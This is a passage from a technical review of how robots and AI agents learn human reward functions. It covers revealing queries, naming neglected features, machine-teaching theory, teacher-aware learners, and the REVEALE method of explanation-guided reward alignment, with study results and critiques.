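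The balance also shifts as the robot learns. In the cup task, asking "A or B?" yields 0.36 bits of information the first time and 0.22 bits the second time, whichever answer the person gave first. As the robot becomes more certain, the information left to gain approaches zero and the second term determines which question it asks. Habibian and colleagues prove that a robot following this rule therefore moves from informative questions to revealing ones without being told to switch. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that every answer is consistent with them.

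If a robot is certain of the weights, its summary has no spread, so its most revealing question would show the same route twice. Volume removal also gives that question its top score, for no good reason. Here the question at least shows the person exactly what the robot intends to do. But if the route is wrong, choosing between two copies of it cannot correct the robot. The person would need another way to object, such as rejecting both options.

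### What people concluded from the questions

Habibian and colleagues first tested their model in an online survey. Fifty people watched videos of a robot arm asking sets of three questions about three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and the ball in the other half. It always asked the most revealing questions it could find. After each set, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001).

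Another survey of 50 people compared questions that varied both height and distance from the ball with questions that varied only one. How well people understood the robot did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.66). The researchers expect that varying every preference at once would confuse people if there were more than three.

Both surveys used only questions designed to be revealing. To compare them with other kinds, the researchers simulated 100 people answering 20 questions in each of two tasks, one with the arm and one with a car. The simulated people learned no more about what the robot knew from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from purely revealing questions than from random ones. With λ = 1, a robot using the combined rule learned as quickly as the informative robot and showed what it knew as clearly as the revealing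 one. Its questions were also slightly easier to answer than the purely informative ones, although both got harder over time.

As expected, varying λ from 0.5 to 1,000 moved the robot from one extreme to the other. Even at 0.5, its questions were more revealing than those of the purely informative robot. Simulated people who remembered the last three questions got a better idea of what the robot knew, but those who remembered only the latest one never did. The simulated people interpreted the questions using the same model the robot used to choose them, so the results show how revealing the questions can be when that model is right.

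The purely informative robot may also have done badly because of the options it could offer. According to the 2022 journal version of *Here's What I've Learned*, the robot picks from questions made in advance by adding random noise to an arm trajectory and pairing the results. These pairs will usually differ in several features at once. A robot that could design its own options might keep the features it has already learned about the same in both, and this need not lose much information. If the robot already knows that people want the dishes stacked, an option that fails to stack them makes the answer less useful as evidence about height.

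Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They did each task once with the informative robot and once with the combined robot, without knowing which was which, and answered eight questions each time. They found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on particular parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the behaviour the two robots had learned did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). The revealing questions probably did not slow learning by much, although ratings from only ten people could miss a moderate difference.

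The researchers did not analyse another scale, on whether the robot improved, because people answered its two items inconsistently. One item, on whether the robot kept asking things the person thought it already knew, would have been the most direct measure of the problem the method is meant to solve.

A second study, with ten new people, tested whether understanding the robot has practical benefits. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use and whether to place the cup at the front or the back. The researchers prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined robot, participants correctly recognised that it had learned the shelf and position preferences but not the cup preference. After twelve questions from the informative robot, they were undecided about whether it had learned each of the three. The difference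 between the robots was significant for each preference (p < 0.001).

In the dish-stacking task, participants answered up to twelve questions and could stop after any of them to deploy the robot. The robot's regret typically fell below 0.2, the threshold for having learned their preferences, after two to four questions. People teaching the informative robot never felt confident enough to deploy it and answered all twelve. Those teaching the combined robot deployed it after about six. One participant changed their preferences several times, so it was unclear when that person's robot was ready.

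Six questions is still more than the robot needed, but much better than twelve, especially since people might have continued with the informative robot if the study had let them. The result is weaker evidence about robots that are confidently wrong. The robot in the stacking task could learn what people wanted, and its later questions increasingly resembled the behaviour it had settled on. The sorting task tested a failure to learn, but that robot's questions showed it was unsure about the cup. A robot that had settled on the wrong cup would have offered it consistently, and participants would have had to notice the error for themselves.

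Some participants also said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on. For example, one option might stack the dishes but carry them at the wrong height, while the other carries them at the right height but doesn't stack them. The researchers had expected people to choose according to whichever preference mattered more to them. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show what the agent has learned, but should vary only one when it is meant to gather information. Bıyık and colleagues had already tried something similar in simulation, by adding a term that favours pairs of options differing mainly in a single feature.

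### Naming the feature the person neglected

A robot can avoid some of this confusion by naming the feature in words, provided it can work out which one to name. Merker and colleagues developed a method for the coffee-cup robot, whose teacher had let the distance from the laptop vary while concentrating on other things. They give every feature its own rationality parameter, so the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

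exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here β₁ measures how consistently the person attends to the first feature, and θ₁ measures how much they care about it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstration, so a product near zero could mean either that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they don't attend to it.

The robot can still tell that one of the two is likely, because people keep a feature fairly constant when they are trying to control it. Suppose the cup's tilt is 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 in three demonstrations, while closeness to the laptop is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is 0.0001 for tilt and 0.16 for closeness. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied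 when the demonstrator was pursuing it and when the demonstrator was ignoring it.

The robot then uses a Bayesian test to compare every possible set of neglected features. For each set, it multiplies the prior probability by the chance of seeing each observed variance if that set is correct. Suppose the variance in closeness is 8 times as likely if the person neglected closeness, and the variance in tilt is only 0.1 times as likely if they neglected tilt. With equal priors, the results are:

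| Neglected features | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 10% |
| Closeness only | 8 | 81% |
| Tilt only | 0.1 | 1% |
| Both | 0.8 | 8% |

The robot would say that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop. The multiplication assumes that the features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person attended to, but real features are often correlated. For example, a wide detour around a laptop also takes longer.

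Each extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. Merker and colleagues keep the number down by first asking a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This filter also prevents pointless questions about features that vary a lot but that nobody cares about. But if someone has an unusual preference, the filter might remove the feature the robot should ask about.

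After naming the feature, the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. For the original demonstrations, it sets a low β for the named feature and a high β for the rest, and it does the opposite for the new ones. Someone concentrating on the laptop, as the robot asked, may let the cup tilt. Without this reweighting, the robot would take that as evidence that tilt matters less than it had thought.

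In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five new ones. When the first ten neglected one feature, asking about the feature the test identified led to better rewards than asking about randomly chosen ones. When they neglected two, the size of the advantage depended on which two. Neglecting height above the table did little harm to begin with, because trajectories that were good on the other three features were often good on height too. The method also matched or beat random questions when the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the scene and used GPT-5.2 as the filter.

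### How well the question worked with people

In the study with twelve people and a real arm, Merker and colleagues combined each person's new demonstrations with the same initial set. They then measured how much the reward changed, as a fraction of the range across the test trajectories:

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Asked with no guidance | −0.018 |
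| Carried the cup the way it thought best, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the improvement was only about 2% of the range. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

However, this advantage depended on the reweighting, which the robot applied only when it had named a feature. Without the reweighting, the demonstrations from that condition also made the result worse, by 0.017. When reweighting was applied in every condition, naming the feature gave better results than the other conditions, but not significantly (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that reweighting is justified only after the robot has told people what to focus on, because otherwise it would be guessing what they attended to.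 This is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but it is still unclear how much of the benefit came from better demonstrations and how much from a better way of interpreting them.

The sentence clearly changed what people did. When the robot named the distance from a person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance. This suggests that people were less careful about features the robot hadn't mentioned, which is the assumption behind the reweighting.

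But demonstrations of the named feature also varied more, because people interpreted the sentence in two ways. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the cup as far away as possible. Others moved it closer than they had in the other conditions, to show a safe working distance. The two kinds of demonstration pull the robot's estimate in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a visualisation of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

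People who watched the robot carry the cup often misjudged which feature it was unsure about, whereas people in Habibian and colleagues' surveys could read a robot's uncertainty from its motion, possibly because a single run shows only the robot's best guess. Two options side by side also show which features differ, so people can see what the robot is asking about.

The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the variance test is wrong. If the robot wrongly named tilt, reweighting would discount the original demonstrations as evidence about tilt, even though the person had controlled tilt carefully.

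The study also did not test whether the question can distinguish people who neglected a feature from people who don't care about it. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop. The agent would ask someone who was indifferent to focus on the laptop, and that person would have no simple way to reply that it doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues propose asking first whether the feature matters, and requesting demonstrations only if it does.

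Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.48). However, everyone gave the same number of demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues expect the main saving in practice to come from people needing to give fewer. Preferences were also split, with five people preferring the sentence, five preferring to watch the robot and two preferring no guidance.

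## Whether seeing the agent's estimate makes teaching faster

A robot that asks questions has to guess what would be useful to know, whereas a person who already knows what they want could in principle pick better examples than any the robot would request. *Machine teaching* is the study of the smallest or best set of examples that teaches a given learner a given target. The size of the smallest such set is the target's *teaching dimension*.

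*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a threshold on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the threshold are labelled negative and the rest positive, and the learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it receives labelled points at random, it needs about 1,000. If it chooses the points itself, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, a negative point just below it and a positive point just above. In general, the number of examples needed grows as 1/error when they are random and as log(1/error) when the learner chooses them, while the teacher needs two for any error. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the comparison between random and chosen examples as its standard case for active learning.

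In the cup task, w works like the threshold. Each pair of routes has a value of w at which people's preference switches from one to the other, such as 0.47 for routes A and B. The four routes make six pairs, with switching points between 0.29 and 0.67. If a person with w = 0.65 always chooses correctly, the robot can learn at best that w is between 0.64 and 0.67. Two comparisons, D over C and B over D, are enough to establish that range.

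| Who picks the examples | Threshold to within 0.001 | Cup task, w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random order) | about 1,000 | 4.7 on average |
| The learner | about 10 | 3 |
| A teacher who knows the answer | 2 | 2 |

With so few comparisons available, the teacher saves the robot only one question. The two ideal examples are also very hard for a real person to give. They work because each compares options the person values almost equally, and people choose unreliably between such options. With β = 5, someone with w = 0.65 would choose B over D only 51% of the time.

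The teacher in these cases never needs to see the learner's estimate, because two examples on either side of the true value rule out every other value, whatever the learner believed beforehand. But *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that classic results of this kind assume a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples. Modern learners usually choose a single hypothesis by optimisation, and a teacher may not be able to predict which one.

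Zhu and colleagues give the example of ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimates towards zero. Suppose someone tries to teach such a learner the number 0.65 with a single example worth 0.65. If the strength of the pull is 0.1, the learner will estimate 0.65/1.1, or 0.59. A teacher who knows the strength can exaggerate and give 0.715 from the start. A teacher who doesn't know it can't predict the estimate or choose the right exaggeration, so seeing the 0.59 helps. They can then work out the strength and give 0.715 as a second example, which brings the estimate to exactly 0.65.

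### The fewest demonstrations that identify a reward

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) brought machine teaching to IRL in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. Every demonstrated action rules out the reward weights under which some other action would have been better. Their algorithm tests random weights to estimate the volume that remains, and keeps adding the demonstration that shrinks this volume most.

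Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this often stops too early. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions from the same place, the remaining volume falls to zero even though many different reward functions may still fit. Their own method avoids measuring volumes:

1. Find the best behaviour under the true weights.
2. List every constraint which that behaviour puts on the weights, each of the form "this action is at least as good as that one".
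3. Remove any constraint that follows from the others. In the cup task, this reduces six comparisons to two.
4. Work out which of the remaining constraints each possible demonstration would reveal.
5. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that reveals the most constraints not yet covered.

Computer scientists call the last step a *set cover* problem. Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was one action on one square.

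| Method | Demonstrations | Reward lost | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 test points | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million test points | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The set-cover method uses more demonstrations, but they teach the right behaviour. Showing the correct action on about a fifth of the grid's 81 squares was enough for the learner to act correctly on almost all of them. The method picks demonstrations greedily, so it may miss the smallest possible set. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for a related learner that copies behaviour directly, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

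A learner that asks good questions can come close to this benchmark. In another test on 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared the set-cover demonstrations with three rules for choosing questions. With the best rule, the learner asked about the situation where its current plan could plausibly lose the most reward, and the answers were nearly as informative as the teacher's demonstrations. With another rule, the learner asked about the situation where it was least sure what to do, and this ended up no better than asking at random. If a robot already uses the best rule, a well-informed teacher can't speed it up much.

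A fixed set of demonstrations can also fail to help. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) left methods that use one out of its experiments because earlier work in the same environment had found the set-cover method no better than random demonstrations. This may be because the method assumes a learner that draws every possible conclusion from each demonstration. Many learners adjust their estimate only slightly each time, so the best next demonstration depends on their current estimate.

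### Teachers who can see the learner

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied learners of this kind. After each example, the learner takes one step that reduces its error on that example. The step changes its distance from the target as follows:

new distance² = old distance² + η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Difficulty is the squared length of the step before scaling by η, and usefulness measures how well the step points towards the target. The best teacher picks the example that makes the new distance smallest, so it usually starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

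A teacher has to know the learner's current estimate to judge which examples would be useful. Suppose a robot has ten features and only its weight on closeness is wrong. A person who can see this will give an example about closeness, while someone who can't and picks a feature at random each time will need ten tries on average to reach the right one. Seeing the estimate saves more tries when the robot has more features.

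Liu and colleagues prove that, for suitable learners, a teacher who sees the learner's weights and can construct any example needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/error). In simulations with artificial data and images of handwritten digits, learners with this teacher converged much faster than learners given random examples. A control learner received the examples the informed teacher had selected, but in random order, and learned more slowly than learners whose teachers chose each example in response to their progress. The advantage therefore came partly from the choice of examples and partly from their timing.

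The informed teacher in those experiments could read the learner's weights directly. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher has to work them out by setting the learner an exam. The number of questions depends on how much each answer reveals:

- If the learner answers with a number that reveals its exact prediction, the teacher needs one question per feature. The experiment with handwritten digits used 24 features, so this would take 24 questions.
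- If the learner reports the number only when it is positive, and otherwise reports zero, the teacher needs two questions per feature, or 48.
- If the learner answers only yes or no, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of features. For 24 features, that is several hundred at least. The teacher must also know the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all would leave every answer the same.

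If the teacher could see the learner's weights, the exam would be unnecessary. The published comparison for yes-or-no answers leaves out the exam rounds, so it measures how fast the learner improves from the teaching examples, not the teacher's total work.

The paper also shows how often the teacher has to examine the learner. If the teacher's and learner's features are related in a simple enough way, one exam at the start is sufficient, because the teacher can calculate what each later example will do. If the learner forgets some of what it has been taught, this calculation fails, and the teacher has to keep examining the learner to retain the guarantee of fast teaching. For a two-way exchange, this suggests that repeated displays are most useful when the person can't predict how the agent will update, and hardly anyone can predict this for a robot.

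The teacher's picture of the learner has to be accurate, though. With a less precise exam, the number of examples needed can grow with 1/error², the same rate as for random examples. Making the error ten times smaller then takes a hundred times as many examples, whereas a well-informed teacher needs only a fixed number of extra ones. A person who only half understands a display could similarly lose much of its benefit.

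Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended these ideas to learning a reward function from demonstrations. Their learner drives a simulated car along roads with other cars, stones, grass, pedestrians and a lane reserved for shared cars. At the start it can already avoid cars and stones. The researchers compared three teachers:

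- One knows the learner's weights and its update rule. It picks the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target, and under certain conditions it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/error).
- One knows neither, but regularly tests how the learner drives. It then demonstrates the situation with the largest gap in reward between the learner's driving and its own.
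- One gives demonstrations at random.

Over ten runs, the fully informed teacher brought the weights to their target fastest, and the testing teacher was much faster than the random one. On the shared-car lane, the testing teacher reduced the lost reward faster than the fully informed teacher, because it first targeted the mistakes that lost the most reward. So a teacher can do very well by watching behaviour, without seeing any weights.

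However, the learner took 200 test drives after every five demonstrations, five from each of 40 starting points. Kamalaruban and colleagues count only the demonstrations. A person couldn't watch 200 drives between lessons, so they would need a display that picks out the most revealing ones. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) points out that the testing teacher also needs the true reward function to measure the gap. People can't write down their own reward function, but they can often tell which mistake bothers them most.

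### When the learner can't represent the target

Seeing the learner's mistakes can make teaching worse if the learner can't correct them. In a second experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that the shared-car lane was good to drive in unless police were present. The learner's reward function, a weighted sum, couldn't express this combination. The testing teacher kept finding a large error there, so it demonstrated that situation every time, but the learner never improved. Across all the roads, this learner ended up worse than one given random demonstrations, which also covered other skills. When the learner had a more flexible reward function, the testing teacher was again clearly faster.

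A person could make the same mistake with the cup robot. If the robot has no feature for tilt, the person will see the cup tip on every run and may use all their corrections trying to stop it. The display needs to show which features the robot has, so the person can see that tilt is missing.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses this problem with a row of five squares. From left to right, the squares are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but the learner can only tell whether it is on the middle one. An expert would alternate between the two rightmost squares, for an average of 0.75 per step. The learner sees only that the expert keeps away from the middle, so it could copy this equally well by alternating between the two leftmost squares, for an average of −0.75.

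A teacher who knows what the learner can see would alternate between the middle square and the one to its right. This earns only 0.25 per step, but the worst the learner can then do is alternate between the middle square and the one to its left, for −0.25. The teacher therefore teaches better by doing the task less well, which a teacher who didn't know about the learner's limited view would have no reason to do.

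Haug and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity called *teaching risk*. They scale the true weights so that their squares add up to 1, and take the length of the part that the learner can't see. If the cup robot lacks only tilt, and tilt has a weight of 0.6 on this scale, the teaching risk is 0.6. In the row of squares it is 1, the highest possible value, because the one square the learner recognises is worth nothing. When the learner matches the teacher's behaviour perfectly as far as it can see, the reward it loses is at most

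teaching risk × difference between the teacher's and learner's true feature totals

The remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour. In each round, their teacher adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. The researchers tested this on 100 random grids with 100 true features and 70 that the teacher could add. The learner performed significantly better than when the teacher added features at random, and almost as well as with a teacher that simulated the learner's whole training for every possible feature, which took far longer. A teacher can therefore choose useful features without knowing the learner's weights or how the learner updates them. But the method needs the true weights, and the person has to recognise what the robot's features represent.

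### Learners that know they are being taught

The learners described so far treat a carefully chosen example like any other. A learner that knows its teacher is choosing the examples, like the pragmatic robot in the kitchen game, can also draw conclusions from the ones it didn't get. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) notes that learning theory has a separate measure for this case, the recursive teaching dimension.

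Brown and Niekum built a learner of this kind for IRL. For each candidate reward function, it compares the demonstrations with the ones a good teacher would have picked, and it lowers the candidate's probability if they match poorly. In a ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, it learned more efficiently than standard Bayesian IRL. However, the demonstrations came from the same set-cover algorithm that the learner used to judge them.

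Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, apply the idea to learners that update in small steps, and the robot scouts described earlier use a learner of this type. In each round, the teacher sees a batch of candidate examples and the learner's current prediction for each one. It then picks one example. The learner looks for weights that maximise a likelihood with two parts:

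likelihood = P(example is correct | weights) × P(teacher picks this example | weights)

An ordinary learner uses only the first part. The second is proportional to exp(β × progress), where progress is how far the example would move an ordinary learner towards those weights. In practice, the learner takes its ordinary step, then another in the direction that separates the chosen example from the average of the candidates. If the teacher could have corrected the cup robot on closeness, time or tilt and chose closeness, the robot changes its weight on closeness and also infers that the other two needed less attention.

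The theorems show only that this learner is no slower than an ordinary one, although the paper's abstract calls it provably faster. They also assume that the teacher's choice looks like the best candidate by the learner's own calculation, and that stepping with it instead of the runner-up brings the learner closer to the target. β, the learner's confidence in the teacher, must be large enough. Extending the result from one step to the whole of learning also requires that the candidates be spread evenly over the possible examples, and that a learner closer to the target always have less left to learn.

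The simulations show a much larger advantage than the theorems guarantee. Yuan and colleagues tested regression, image classification and IRL, with IRL run on an eight-by-eight map where every square had its own reward. They repeated each test 20 times, with 20 candidates per round. The teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps. In that time, an ordinary learner with the same teacher made only limited progress on most tasks. The teacher-aware learner beat the ordinary one even when it saw only one of the rejected candidates.

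These results are less encouraging about showing teachers the agent's estimate. The teacher saw the learner's predictions in every round, yet an ordinary learner did only somewhat better with this teacher than with random examples. This teacher had to choose from 20 random candidates, whereas the strongest guarantees assume a teacher who can construct any example. People giving demonstrations are somewhere in between, since they can choose what to show, but only from what the robot arm and the room allow.

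### How well people teach

Yuan and colleagues also tested their learner with 20 university students. Each student taught five-by-five reward maps with red squares for good, blue for bad and white for neutral. In every round they saw ten arrows on different squares and picked the one that would help the learner most. They taught each map to an ordinary learner and to a teacher-aware one. The teacher-aware learner learned more accurate rewards, behaved more like the target and collected more reward (p < 0.01 for each).

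This is good evidence that people choose examples helpfully enough for a learner to exploit. When the teacher chose examples at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated those choices as informative. People also taught it less effectively than the simulated teacher did.

The study can't show whether seeing the learner's estimate helped, because every student saw it. The screen always showed the learner's current reward map next to a map of what the learner would do. Hiding both maps from half the students would have tested this directly.

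The lack of a display might still explain why a robot that expected teaching did no better than a literal one in Milli and Dragan's analysis of demonstrations on a grid, even with people who were trying to teach. Those people planned a whole path without seeing the learner's estimate. The students in Yuan and colleagues' study could see the estimate and only had to choose from ten options. Either difference could have made the students' choices easier to interpret.

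Brown and Niekum cite a 2016 study by Ho and co-authors, *Showing versus Doing*, which found that people demonstrate a task differently when they are teaching it than when they are just doing it. But Milli and Dragan's analysis suggests that some people don't adapt in this way even when they are asked to teach.

Instructions can help people choose demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes used their algorithm to produce such instructions, and a user study supported their usefulness. Zhu and colleagues explain why a robot can give this advice without knowing what the person wants. In the threshold example, the learner doesn't know the target, but it knows that the best examples lie just on either side of it. It can therefore tell the teacher that to teach 0.3, for instance, they should show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. This advice doesn't reveal the robot's estimate, so a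 fair test of showing the estimate should compare it with good instructions as well as with no help.

The coffee-cup study by Merker and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a display because some people got no guidance. But it couldn't separate the benefit of the sentence from the benefit of reweighting the demonstrations. Habibian and colleagues' dish-stacking robot saved people effort by showing them when they could stop teaching, not by learning faster. Sanneman and Shah's prediction that displays would make teaching more efficient is therefore well supported for simulated teachers but still uncertain for people.

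## Approving or rejecting an explained objective, and deciding when to stop

With any teaching method, someone has to decide when the agent's estimate of the objective is good enough to act on. The people who taught the dish-stacking robot decided by watching the questions it asked. A stricter method is to require the agent to explain its objective and act only after the person approves the explanation.

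Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, propose a method of this kind called REVEALE. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. No recording shows a dog on its own, so at least four reward functions fit the data:

| Reward function | What it rewards stopping for | Dog on its own | Plastic bag |
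|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | pedestrians, ignoring dogs | drives on | drives on |
| R2 | pedestrians with dogs | may drive on | drives on |
| R3 (intended) | pedestrians or dogs | stops | drives on |
| R4 | any object | stops | stops |

Suppose the car settles on R2, and a tester asks it to explain its reward as it approaches a person with dogs. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, gives a sample answer in which the car attributes 0.25 of the reward to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a dog alone, a case that appears in neither the recordings nor the test. The tester rejects this explanation. The car then offers the one that R3 would give, which the tester ranks higher.

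The full procedure has five steps:

1. The agent starts with pairs of trajectories, each labelled to show which is better, and uses the Bradley–Terry choice model to form a belief over reward functions.
2. It takes the most probable reward function and explains it at each test state, giving the reward there and the contribution of each feature.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either writes out the correct contributions or ranks the rejected explanation against one from another reward function that the agent considers possible.
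5. The agent rules out every reward function that contradicts the feedback and goes back to step 2. It stops when the tester approves every explanation.

How much the agent learns from a ranking depends on the alternative it offers. Suppose the cup robot's best guess for w is 0.5, the person's true w is 0.8, and the person rejects the explanation for 0.5. If the robot shows the weights for 0.8 next, the person prefers them, and the robot can rule out every value below about 0.64. If it shows the weights for 0.2 instead, the person prefers the original explanation, and the robot can rule out only values below about 0.36.

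The pseudocode in the earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE* (2023), ends only with full approval. If the robot has no feature for tilt, a person who cares about tilt should never approve, so the procedure continues until someone abandons it.

### How much each piece of feedback settles

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about rewards that are weighted sums of features. One is that if the agent trusts the labels completely, its final reward function agrees with all the labels and feedback, which is true almost by definition.

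Another proposition is that a single exact explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity. It applies to *gradient* explanations, which show how much the reward changes when each feature changes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these numbers are the weights. A tester who writes out the correct explanation is therefore giving the agent the correct weights, which few people could do.

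Because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, every test state produces the same list of contributions, and a tester learns nothing new about the weights by adding more states. Approval is also a much stronger signal than a tester might expect, because the agent records an approved explanation as exactly right. If the cup robot shows weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and someone whose true w is 0.8 approves them as close enough, the robot will rule out 0.8.

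The third proposition covers testers who only rank explanations. Each ranked pair cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. If random pairs halve the remaining space on average, removing x% of it takes

number of pairs = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

or about 3.3 pairs for 90% and 6.6 for 99%. This argument comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their proof assumes that a random pair is equally likely to eliminate any of the wrong reward functions. But reward functions close to the true one agree with it about nearly every pair, so they are much harder to eliminate.

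With two features, the difference between two sets of weights can be measured as an angle, from 0° for identical preferences to 180° for opposite ones. A random pair eliminates a candidate 90° from the truth half the time, but eliminates one only 9° away just one time in twenty. If all directions are equally likely, the average share left after k pairs is 1/(k + 1), not 1/2ᵏ. The same calculation with four features gives a result closer to the formula:

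| | Pairs to remove 90% | Pairs to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Two features | 9 | 99 |
| Four features | 5 | 14 |

This matters less than it might seem, because the remaining candidates are mostly close to the truth. A bigger practical problem is that the pairs are not random, since the agent draws its alternatives from its current belief. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of random pairs may fail in practice. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 64 ranked pairs when the reward was a weighted sum. If every pair had halved the candidates, 64 pairs would have left fewer than one in 10¹⁹. Rewards computed by a neural network, which the formula doesn't cover, needed 256 pairs.

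The last proposition is that even an exact saliency map leaves up to 2ᵈ possible reward functions when there are d features, because saliency maps in this method show the size of each feature's effect but not whether it is good or bad. For example, the cup robot's map would look the same whether its objective was to avoid the laptop or to get as close to it as possible.

### Results in five simulated domains

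Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated domains in which the training data left out something important:

- In WaterWorld, water is always in the same places during training, so the agent may learn to avoid the places instead of the water.
- DogWalk is the car example.
- In LavaLand, lava never appears during training.
- In AVNav, which involves choosing a driving route, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records.
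- In CoinRush, coins and enemies have fixed colours during training but not in the test.

The comparison method learned from the same labelled trajectories without explanations. The table gives the average reward in the test environments over 60 random seeds, when the tester ranked pairs of explanations:

| Domain | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency map | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
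| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations brought the agent close to the best possible reward in every domain except AVNav, where they closed about two-thirds of the gap. More trajectories could not have done this, because extra data from the same source still contained no lava and no lone dogs. The researchers varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048, and the comparison method stopped improving at 128 for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

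In DogWalk, the agent did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations at all. The maps correctly showed that dogs mattered, but the agent couldn't tell whether to stop for them. Feedback from exact saliency maps gave the same score of −15.6, so better answers from the tester would not have helped. In the workshop paper, the agent also did worse with saliency maps (−13.5) than with no explanations (−6.10). Saliency maps worked perfectly in WaterWorld, where the agent only had to find out which feature mattered.

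Average reward can also hide dangerous behaviour. With ranked gradient explanations, the DogWalk agent earned an almost perfect average reward but still entered risky states about 11% of the time.

None of the feedback in these experiments came from people, and Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester's answers are accurate. The follow-up paper describes explanation-based checks as simple and effective for non-experts but offers no user study. It leaves to future work guarantees for testers who make mistakes, explanations in ordinary language, and ways to need fewer tests.

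A single wrong ranking permanently rules out the true weights, so mistakes could matter a great deal. If someone ranks each pair correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 64 right is about 4%. The neural-network version only penalises disagreement with the feedback, so mistakes should affect it less.

Accurate rankings also depend on the tester noticing what an explanation implies. Someone who sees 0.15 for dogs has to imagine a dog alone in the road and realise that 0.15 is too low. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which is about coding agents, points out that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. A simulation of the car driving past a lone dog would be such a counterexample and would probably be easier to reject than a list of numbers, but someone would first have to think of simulating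 it.

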